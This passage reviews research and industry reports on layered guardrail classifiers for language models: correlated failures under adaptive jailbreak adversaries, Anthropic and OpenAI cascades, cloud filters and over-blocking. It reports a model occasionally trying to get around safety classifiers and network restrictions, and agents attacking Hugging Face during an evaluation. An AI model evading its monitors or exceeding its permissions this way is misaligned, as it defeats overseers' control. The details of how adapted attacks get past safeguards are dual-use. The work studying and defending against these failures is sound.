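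The alternative adversary changed the ranking. It breached far less often overall, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to its much smaller number of tries. But it got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the main adversary, so more effort can't explain the difference. The guard model classified the main adversary's prompts as jailbreaks, but it classified some of the alternative adversary's prompts as benign.

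Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the alternative adversary's attempts against the guard model still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so this is weak evidence that the guard helped. The best safeguard against this adversary was the refusal prompt, which had been useless against the main adversary. A team that tested only against the main adversary would have kept the guard model and probably removed the refusal prompt. Keeping the prompt would have had a serious drawback, though, because it also stopped the main model from answering 39% of the benign requests.

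Tests on unadapted prompts did little to predict these failures. The guard model blocked 98% of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, and the middle-layer probe blocked 89%. After the main adversary had adapted to the probe, the probe blocked none of 300 prompts. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts in a fixed set of attacks but none of 100 adapted ones.

### Three questions about failing together

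Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse when people ask whether safeguards fail together:

- **Same behaviours:** if the adversary adapts to each safeguard separately, can it obtain the same harmful behaviours past both?
- **Same inputs:** if both safeguards receive one identical prompt, do they both fail on it?
- **Whole stack:** if the adversary adapts to all the safeguards at once, how often does it succeed?

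The two-feature example shows why the answers can differ. An adversary can get past B with the input (0.6, 0.2) and past A with (0.2, 0.5), so both classifiers are vulnerable to the same request. Neither of those inputs passes both classifiers. The input (0.3, 0.3) does, but only an adversary who adapts to the pair has a reason to look for it. The joint-miss formula applies to the question about the same inputs, while an operator mostly needs the answer for the whole stack.

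### The same behaviours

To measure how much the safeguards share weaknesses, Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked the main model three times with no safeguard present. The attacks are partly random, so the three runs did not succeed on exactly the same behaviours. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.62. They use this figure as a baseline, which the correlation between two safeguards would have to exceed before it could be attributed to weaknesses the safeguards share.

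No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above the baseline. The seven safeguards form 21 pairs. In the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above the baseline, but by no more than 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 difference among the three estimates of the baseline. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of at most 0.11, because the adversary got past the guard model so rarely that there were few successes to correlate.

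Most of the correlation arose because some behaviours are easy to obtain from this main model and others are hard, whatever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded with no safeguard, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

This result doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. Two safeguards that each have a breach rate of 0.74, with a correlation of 0.6, are both vulnerable on about 66% of the behaviours, compared with 55% if they were independent. Whether the overlap comes from the safeguards or from the behaviours matters to the operator only when choosing a remedy. If easy behaviours are responsible, a team can't expect to remove the overlap just by choosing safeguards that work in different ways.

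### The same inputs

To test how the same inputs fared against different safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts, 100 from each of the seven attacks on a single safeguard and 100 from an attack on the unprotected model. They ran every prompt through every safeguard and through the unprotected model.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.735 |
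| Likelihood filter | 0 | 0.735 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 0.735 |
| Anomaly filter | 7 | 0.728 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.711 |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 0.713 |
| Perturbation vote | 0 | 0.570 |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.014 |

The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote never block a prompt themselves. They act by changing how the main model answers.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had no effect, so both "failed" wherever the main model gave a harmful answer, and their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. Without the row for the unprotected model, this would look like proof that a filter based on probabilities and a probe of internal activity share a deep weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the same prompts with no safeguard for this reason.

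The prompts also showed little sign of being tailored to particular safeguards. With the guard model excluded, prompts adapted to one safeguard had a breach rate of 0.717 against that safeguard and 0.695 against the others. These rates were similar because most of the safeguards did little to block the prompts, not because attacks transferred from one safeguard to another, which is how researchers often interpret such figures.

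The test on Llama-2-7B-chat, another 2023 model with stronger safety training, showed that a safeguard can block more prompts than another yet prevent fewer breaches. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of them would have failed anyway. The pattern of breaches therefore hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.965 between the results with and without the probe. The anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded.

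### The whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then combined the safeguards and let the main adversary adapt to the whole stack. They compared the result with a prediction based on the separate tests, in which they counted a behaviour as a breach only if the adversary had obtained it despite each safeguard on its own.

| Stack | Predicted breach rate | Measured breach rate | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
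| All seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six, without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Using all six safeguards together lowered the breach rate from 0.65, the rate for the best single safeguard, to 0.57, which was less than half the predicted improvement. Multiplying the six individual breach rates, which assumes the safeguards are independent, would have given an expected rate of 0.14.

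Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. One safeguard can change what the next receives, and testing each safeguard alone can't reveal these effects.

Chance in the attacks may also explain much of the gap. The prediction counts a behaviour as breached only if several separate attacks on it succeed, while a single successful attack breaches the assembled stack. With no safeguard present, one run breached 74% of the behaviours. Given the correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both have breached only about 67%. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore show a gap of about seven percentage points, roughly what the four pairs showed. The prediction is too optimistic under either explanation, but a gap of this size doesn't prove that the safeguards interfere with one another.

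With the guard model included, breaches were too rare for the comparison to be very informative. The full stack had seven breaches in 300 attempts and the guard model alone had nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed report results for assembled stacks only against the main adversary, so it is unknown whether the other six safeguards would have compensated for the guard model's weakness against the alternative adversary.

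### What the full stack refuses

In separate tests, at least one member refused 60 of the 100 benign requests, so the full stack was predicted to refuse the same 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no member had refused by itself.

In this case, interactions among the safeguards are a convincing explanation, because the benign requests were fixed and the count was the same in all three repetitions. The refusal prompt changes the main model's instructions, and the perturbation vote changes the text the model answers. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The probes may have caused further refusals, since they classified internal activity that the other safeguards had already altered.

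Members refused many of the same benign requests, which should have kept the total down. The predicted total was 60, compared with 81 if the members had refused independently. The interactions cancelled this entire reduction.

The full stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench. The guard model alone refused 35% of them, and the unprotected model refused 16%. These requests and the 100 matched ones are harder than ordinary traffic, so the stack would refuse a smaller share of everyday questions. But calibration on everyday text did not reveal the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set each member's threshold to block about 1% of 805 general instructions, and at that setting the middle-layer probe alone blocked 26% of the matched requests.

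The value of the six extra safeguards is therefore doubtful. Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack had two fewer breaches in 300 attempts and refused 57 more of every 100 benign requests. A different selection of safeguards might have refused fewer benign requests, since the likelihood and anomaly filters refused nothing that the main model would have answered, but those two filters also stopped hardly any attacks.

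### How far these results reach

On Llama 2, the adversary breached only 15% of behaviours with no safeguard. The full stack had no breaches in 300 attempts, which Alotaibi and Ahmed describe as finding no successful attack rather than as a breach rate of zero. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards had a breach rate of 0.063. The predicted rate of 0.013 was again too low, and this time the stack did no better than its best member alone, which had a rate of 0.053. The full stack also refused every benign request, but half of the matched ones had already failed with no safeguard.

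On Llama 2, it was unclear whether the breaches involved the same behaviours. There were so few breaches that the three estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too wide a range for a useful comparison. This kind of analysis works only if safeguards fail fairly often, so it can't show whether two good safeguards share a weakness, which is what an operator using them would most want to know.

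The perturbation vote also had different effects on the two models. On Vicuna, it lowered the breach rate when both systems received identical prompts. On Llama 2, the breach rate was 0.50 when the adversary faced the vote, more than three times the rate when it attacked the unprotected model. Most of the difference came from the prompts, because adapting to the vote had produced prompts that were also stronger against the unprotected model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the unprotected model those same prompts, its breach rate was 0.42, and the remaining difference could be chance.

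The labels are another source of error. A language model graded most of the answers, and when it graded the same answer twice, its verdict on whether there had been a breach changed in 4.7% of cases. It declined to grade 240 of the 8,003 answers, so a different model graded those. One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdict. The researcher agreed with the grader on 79% of a random sample of the clear cases but only 56% of the cases where the grader's repeated verdicts were split.

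With human labels, breach rates were up to 0.06 higher, and no pair of safeguards that excluded the guard model exceeded the baseline correlation. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 0.74 and 0.03, but they make the small differences among the weaker safeguards unreliable.

The study also covers only single prompts, one set of behaviours and two small, three-year-old models. The seven defences it tests differ in mechanism (a classifier, a probe, a statistic, an added instruction) rather than in the type of harm they cover. Only one is a trained guard model, and it covers all harms. The results therefore do not show how well separate classifiers for weapons, fraud and self-harm would work together against the same adversaries.

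### Would specialists do better?

No equivalent measurement seems to exist for a stack of specialist classifiers. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) looked for earlier measurements of correlated failure in a stack of defences and found only one. Yang's description of it matches Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-safeguard study. Hassan and colleagues come closest with BAGEL, but BAGEL has no veto rule and they did not test it against an adaptive adversary.

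Specialists may add less protection against adaptation than their number suggests. If ten specialists cover ten subjects, a request about weapons may trigger only the weapons specialist, so the adversary doesn't have to make any further changes to get past the other nine. Specialists for other subjects let the stack cover more kinds of request, but they don't make any one kind harder to disguise. If this argument is right, the breach rate for weapons requests under adaptation would be close to the rate with the weapons specialist alone.

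However, a request's subject is harder to change than its form. Someone who wants information about a weapon has to ask about it in some way, but can vary the style and framing. A specialist that recognised the subject itself would resemble classifier C in the two-feature example, though Fomin's tests give reason to doubt that specialists reliably recognise subjects.

Results in *Poly-Guard* suggest that this recognition can be fragile. *Poly-Guard* compared five guard models using only harmful examples that all five had flagged in their original form. After deliberate changes to the examples, average miss rates exceeded 60% for Aegis Defensive and LLM Guard, and 90% for Granite Guardian. Miss rates were lower in the most severe categories. The share of examples that all five guards missed could be much smaller than these individual rates.

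Yang's own study measures joint misses directly, though without an adaptive adversary. It tests checks that decide whether to allow each action by an AI agent, which can delete files or send data as well as write text. Yang ran 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked, through four language models acting as general judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text.

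| Pair | Individual miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed different actions, almost independently of each other. The two judges missed the same actions about five times as often as independence would predict, even though each was slightly more accurate than the rules. A stack of specialists built on similar language models may be more like the two judges.

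The near-independence of the rules is probably somewhat overstated. Developers had tuned the rules on 300 of the actions, and when another 630 exposed gaps, they added rules to close them. On the remaining 189, which came from outside, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. The rate at which the rules and a judge both missed these actions was about midway between what independence and complete overlap would produce, without adjusting for some actions being harder than others.

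Yang also found that a classifier's individual accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate by 20% but added no catches to any group of three judges, because the judges already caught those actions. Across 560 actions, adding a fourth judge to each of the four possible groups of three produced 22 more catches in total, while adding the original rules produced 86. These counts treat an action that a judge refers to a person as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the fourth judge adds 21 and the rules add 31, so part of the rules' advantage depends on what happens to referred actions.

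Yang warns operators not to treat such results as protection against an adaptive adversary. Someone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them, and near-independence on a fixed set of actions would not prevent that. In terms of the two-feature example, the rules and the judges have the advantage of depending on different features, but the wording the rules match is not a conserved feature.

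The most direct evidence on how specialized classifiers handle adapted inputs comes from image recognition. *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017) proposed classifiers that each learn a subset of the possible classes, plus one generalist that learns them all. The subsets reflect the mistakes that altered images tend to cause. If images of one class are usually mistaken for two or three others, one specialist learns to distinguish those. All the specialists trained on an image's true class should vote for it, so a split vote suggests that someone has altered the image to fool one of the classifiers.

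Combining a generalist classifier with specialists assumes that no alteration can fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists in the same way, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that this arrangement was not robust to an adaptive adversary. A later design, in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), did considerably better than one generalist or a group of generalists, even against an adversary with full access to the classifiers. *CARE* (2024) reviewed work on security applications, found studies on both sides, and concluded that it was still unclear whether combining classifiers makes a system more robust.

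The image studies apply only partly to text. Small changes to an image can fool a classifier without a person noticing, but changes to a prompt are visible and may alter the request. Image specialists also vote on the same set of classes, so several of them are relevant to every image. A guardrail with one specialist per subject may have no other classifier that could contradict that specialist.

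## How do deployed AI services layer their classifiers?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have published accounts of the guardrails on their services. Their most elaborate layers cover a few subjects where one breach could do great harm, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both companies arrange the classifiers in these layers mainly as a cascade, in which a first check that uses little computation examines everything and sends suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one.

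A simple cascade blocks an input only if both checks flag it. If the first check escalates 950 of 1,000 malicious inputs and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 855. A perfect second check would raise this only to 950, because it never receives the other 50. Operators therefore give the first check a low threshold, which is practical because its false alarms only add some computing.

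### From two classifiers to a cascade at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, in which one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the main model wrote it. The developers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content and used it to generate artificial training examples. When a new threat appeared, they could amend the constitution and generate more data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the successor, reports that the earlier system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

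Some harmful exchanges could get past both classifiers. The output classifier received the answer without the prompt, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of the question. The input classifier could miss a request whose parts were scattered through a longer, harmless text. Disguises of this kind also made the main model less capable, lowering its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another.

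Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. This took 50% more compute than the pair, so they built a cascade. A small language model checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier three times its size. The small model still accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute because it ran on every exchange.

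The final version uses a linear probe as the first check. On a main model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion.

Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a score after every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so if every token in them counted as harmful, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave most weight in training to the passages with the highest averages. This penalized the probe heavily for a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange, but not for a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful one.

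If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic that ended on January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, that is about 5,500 escalated and 50 flagged. The flagged exchanges include correct flags, and nearly all traffic is benign, so the false alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05%.

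To measure protection, Anthropic paid testers to look for a single method that would get the main model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious weakness if it produced answers to more than five, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' attempts | Production traffic refused |
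|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well supported, though part of it came from running the classifiers more efficiently. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the new design accounts for only part of that drop. Anthropic's newer implementation of the old design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more often than the two versions before it.

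The evidence on protection is weaker. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also protected different main models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties between tests. No tester found a method that obtained all eight answers from the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find such methods for the cascade of two language models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the British and American government AI institutes also tested versions of the system, but the counts in the table come from Anthropic's own programme.

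The probe may also help because its mistakes differ from those of a classifier that processes the text separately. On about 7,000 recorded attempts by testers, its scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the larger text classifier also reduced breaches much more than averaging the two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result somewhat, but equal weights did nearly as well. Classifiers' inputs can apparently matter as much as their training data in determining whether they miss the same attacks.

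### What happens to a flagged request on Claude

According to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses the same two steps. A probe examines the main model's activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which checks the input and the output. These checks cover everything the main model processes, including files, search results and material from connected tools, so a document attached to a harmless question can trigger a flag.

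If the flag concerns cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over the exchange. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But Opus 4.8 still has to handle malicious requests safely, so the protection depends partly on its refusals and its lower capability.

Claude Fable 5's safeguard against helping people develop advanced language models at first limited the model's effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company later made these flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 instead, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. A visible fallback lets a legitimate user notice a mistake and complain, but it also shows an adaptive attacker which attempts failed.

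Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, cover cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model. Most cybersecurity tasks still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has also added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. The agent's own behavior can be a reason for such a check. While monitoring its internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. These attempts, together with rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

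The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic has temporarily widened the safety margin while it works on reducing false alarms. Outsiders can't derive a miss rate from these comparisons with Anthropic's own earlier models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators of the model, but they may not have tested the classifiers.

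### OpenAI's topic filters and monitors

OpenAI's first check asks a broader question than Anthropic's. In systems that OpenAI described in 2025, a fast classifier determined only whether a conversation was about a sensitive subject such as biology, and a costlier model then decided whether it was dangerous. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, the company describes several layers built around that design:

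| Check | What it examines | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifiers | Every conversation, partly through the main model's activity | The safety reasoner examines the conversation |
| Safety reasoner, a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard | The conversation, against a list of threats | The service blocks high-risk answers |
| Activation classifiers, for higher-risk uses | The main model's activity as it writes | The answer pauses while a separate check decides |
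| Misalignment monitor | An agent's reasoning and actions, with the conversation | The service can pause or end the conversation |

The first three cover biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. The fourth covers agents that exceed their instructions, for example by deleting data the user did not ask them to delete.

A topic classifier doesn't have to recognise bad intent. A dangerous biology question disguised as homework is still about biology, so it should reach the safety reasoner. As a result, the reasoner also has to examine many harmless questions about the same subject. A request that hides its subject could still escape detection. OpenAI reduces this risk by running two kinds of topic classifier, one based on the main model's activity and one in use since earlier models, and escalating a conversation if either flags it. The stack thus needs only one flag in the first step,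 but requires the first and second steps to agree.

OpenAI also trained Astra's own biology refusals separately from the classifiers. Its stated aim was to make their failures less correlated, which is sensible because Llama Guard's flags overlapped closely with the main model's refusals in Wang and colleagues' tests. Showing whether this worked would require counting the harmful requests that both Astra and the classifiers missed.

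The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. It does not cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers. On another, the Responses API, it can only send alerts about certain requests because it cannot link them into one conversation.

Repeated flags can lead to a review of the whole account, tighter restrictions or a ban. OpenAI relies on this partly because it expects someone developing a biological weapon to need help at many steps. If ten malicious requests each had an independent 20% chance of passing every check, the chance of all ten passing would be about one in ten million. However, a method that works on one request may work on the next, so the real chance could be far higher. Both companies therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that succeed on many different requests.

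SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested the protected configuration, though OpenAI published the results. Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1.0%. These rates are for the whole service because SecureBio counted both blocks and the main model's refusals, including answers that avoided the question. A missed request is not necessarily a dangerous breach, since SecureBio noted in its earlier test that the answers varied in risk.

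Four private companies searched for jailbreaks. They had more information than ordinary users have, including feedback on which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help developing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), and the company added countermeasures.

### Tests with the classifiers switched off

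Many of the safety figures in system cards describe the main model alone. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about severe biological risks, Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. OpenAI ran this test without the production safeguards, so neither figure measures the classifiers or shows how many such prompts would have succeeded on the live service. The prompts were also designed to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, which exaggerates the difference between the two models.

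Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests in its standard safety tests, but acknowledges in the same document that it needs to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. A service can therefore block benign requests even when its main model rarely refuses them. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, without production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. More therefore depends on the classifiers to catch those requests, though the tests did not measure how many they would catch.

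The same distinction matters for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack, but this is its own estimate of what would have happened under a different setup.

### Cloud filters with adjustable thresholds

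Businesses that rent a language model from a cloud platform usually get content filters with it. They can adjust how readily the filters flag categories such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, as well as attempts to manipulate the model. The setting names can be misleading, because "low" commonly means a low tolerance for risk, and therefore the strictest filtering.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three such platforms, using the same main model on each and the strictest available settings. The 123 malicious prompts had all succeeded as jailbreaks before. These are the results for the input filters:

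| Platform | Malicious prompts missed, of 123 | Miss rate | Benign prompts blocked, of 1,000 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 58 | 47% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 11 | 9% | 6 | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 9 | 7% | 131 | 13.1% |

Platform 3 caught only two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more benign ones. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were on mathematics questions and 25 on requests to review code. A business whose customers rarely ask about either would see a much lower false-alarm rate. A more lenient setting might also have removed many false alarms without missing many more malicious prompts. Unit 42 tested only the strictest setting, so the results don't show how each platform's misses and false alarms change with the threshold.

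Unit 42 tested the output filters with the input filters off. They caught two harmful answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. The main model had refused many of the prompts, so the filters had less to catch. These counts don't give a miss rate without the number of harmful answers the model wrote.

Unit 42 is independent of the platforms' developers, but its parent company sells AI security products and benefits if the built-in filters look inadequate. Unit 42 also kept the platforms anonymous, so customers can't use the results to choose between them. The tests ended before March 10, 2025, and the platforms may have changed their filters since.

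### Over-blocking in security and biology

A classifier can have a low false alarm rate across all traffic but a high one for a particular profession. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their text classifiers to flag ordinary conversations at the same rate, 0.1%, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

Complaints about over-blocking followed the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic claimed that the fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to a second-hand report in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Generative AI News*. In August, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It still barred dual-use work, which can be put to legitimate or harmful use, in fields such as virology and toxicology, so researchers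 in those fields gained the least from the change.

Security users got a similar reduction with Opus 5, whose classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz also reports that the share of flags on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, while OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on it. Part of the reduction came from a change in policy. The classifiers now allow users to analyse source code but block searches for vulnerabilities in binaries, the compiled form of programs that computers run. Some requests that used to break the rules no longer do, so the drop in flags doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy favours companies that publish only binaries, because outside researchers can't use the model to look for flaws in their products.

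Both developers let verified professionals bypass some of the blocks. Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Verification is little help in an emergency to someone who hasn't already applied. According to Mowshowitz, who relies on reports of the incident, Hugging Face tried to respond to the attack on its systems with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, without first getting an exemption.

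OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, its programme for verified defenders, suggest how much legitimate work the standard safeguards stop. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI chose the tasks and ran the tests, and the standard figures reflect both the main model's refusals and the classifiers.

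Under such programmes, protection depends on who has access to an account as well as on the text of each request. An attacker who takes over a verified account gets the looser safeguards. OpenAI also plans for this threat and requires members of Daybreak Blue to turn on additional account security.

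## What narrows the gaps, and can they be closed?

The most direct way to fill a gap in a stack is to train a specialist for the missing category. The new classifier adds its own false alarms, and in an ensemble that averages scores, such as BAGEL, the team also has to recalibrate the whole group. The larger difficulty is that the team can't train a specialist until it has found enough examples of the missing category.

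### The delay before a new specialist

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, ten of which are a new kind of malicious prompt. If the existing classifiers flag 30% of these, reviewers can find three a day. Collecting 300 examples would take 100 days, and 700 such prompts would pass in the meantime. If the classifiers flag only 5%, collecting 300 would take 600 days. The delay is therefore longest for the kinds of prompts the classifiers miss most often, unless examples also come from another source, such as user reports or paid testers.

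Training a small classifier may take only hours once the examples exist, but the team still has to label them, choose a threshold and measure false alarms before the classifier can safely block anything.

### Training on hard examples

Generating examples is one way to shorten the wait. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly searches for malicious prompts a detector misses and retrains the detector on them. This method addresses misses close to known attacks, where the decision boundary is slightly in the wrong place.

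Chen and colleagues ran ProtectAI's injection detector through up to ten rounds of generated attacks. A language model wrote variants of known malicious prompts, another model answered them, and a judge model scored how harmful each answer was, so that the team could drop variants that no longer worked. The detector then classified the remaining variants, and those it missed became the starting points for the next round. In the hardest configuration, the original detector's accuracy on the generated prompts fell from 95.9% to 37.0% after one round and 31.8% after ten.

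Chen and colleagues then retrained the detector and tested it on about 1,000 held-out prompts. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to between 92.8% and 93.9% after five rounds, depending on the configuration. But rewording known prompts without selecting the hard ones also gave 93.9%. They suspect that their test was too easy to show the benefit of the harder examples.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. These are the error rates of one retrained version after five rounds, on the original test prompts and on automatically altered copies:

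| Kind of prompt | Error measured | Original prompts, before retraining | Original prompts, after | Altered prompts, before retraining | Altered prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | False alarms | 29.6% | 9.7% | 72.4% | 9.7% |
| Role play | Misses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 11.8% |
| Disguised text | Misses | 7.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| Reframed goals | Misses | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
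| Other attacks | Misses | 5.5% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |

On altered prompts, retraining raised the miss rate for every kind of attack. The original detector had caught nearly all the attacks partly because it flagged most altered text, including 72% of the benign prompts. The retrained version is much more usable, but it may not reduce misses for an operator who adopts it for that purpose. The category figures also need some caution, because the paper gives identical results for two pairs of configurations whose overall accuracies differ.

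HASTE adds no delay for users, since the detector stays the same size. The developer does have to generate text and model answers, then retrain the detector.

The test doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to new kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues took the malicious test prompts from the same pool as the starting prompts, so both contain the same kinds of attack. A loop that starts with known attacks mostly generates similar ones, and retraining moves the decision boundary around those. The detector can still classify an attack with quite different features as benign. Its accuracy on generated prompts barely changed after the first round or two, which suggests that later rounds found few new weaknesses. To measure the carry-over, researchers could leave one kind of attack out of the whole loop and then test the detector on it.

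### Sending unfamiliar inputs for closer review

A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs no examples of a new attack, because it measures how far an input is from the training data. An ordinary classifier's score doesn't measure this. A simple detector uses the classifier's internal features to compute the distance from the input to the nearest training example. In the earlier example of a two-feature probe, the new malicious prompt at (0, 10) scored 0.12, like a typical benign prompt, but it was about 10 units from every training example. A distance threshold of 2 would have flagged it.

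Ordinary users also write unusual things, so it is better to send a prompt to a slower check than to block it because of distance alone. Suppose that 2% of a million benign prompts are unusual enough to trigger a review, as are 60 of 100 malicious prompts of a new kind. If the slower check catches 87% of the malicious prompts it receives, the service stops 52 of the 100 but has to do about 20,000 extra reviews. The 40 malicious prompts that resemble familiar text never reach the slower check.

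There is little evidence that this remedy works in language model guardrails. Alotaibi and Ahmed's two filters for unusual text stopped hardly any adapted attacks. But those filters measured how improbable or irregular the text was, not how far it was from a classifier's training examples, so a better measure might stop more attacks.

### Adding a general judge

A general judge needs no labelled examples and can use meaning and context that a small classifier may ignore. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested judges for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which now uses one to protect its public service chatbots.

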